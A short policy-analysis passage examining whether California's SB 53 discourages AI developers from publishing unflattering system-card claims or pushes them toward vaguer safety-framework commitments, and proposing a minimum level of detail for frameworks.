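The system cards from September 2026 give little support to the idea that SB 53 discourages developers from publishing detailed and unflattering claims. The law had been in force for eight months, and Anthropic and OpenAI still published such claims, including Astra's Critical rating. But these are only two companies, and readers can't see any sentences their lawyers removed. A proper test would compare cards from before and after January 2026, using raters who don't know the dates, and include developers that SB 53 doesn't cover.

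Safety frameworks give more support to this worry, since xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty while SB 53 was in force. But xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened promises by rewording them with "may" in 2025, before the law took effect, so the law is unlikely to be the only reason for such changes.

If the law is making frameworks vaguer, the main cause is probably the penalty for breaking a framework's promises, rather than the ban on false statements. A developer that breaks a specific promise can be penalized even if it acted in good faith, so it is safer promising only to act "as appropriate", which is hard to violate. Legislators could reduce this incentive to be vague, without weakening the ban on false statements, by setting a minimum level of detail for every framework.
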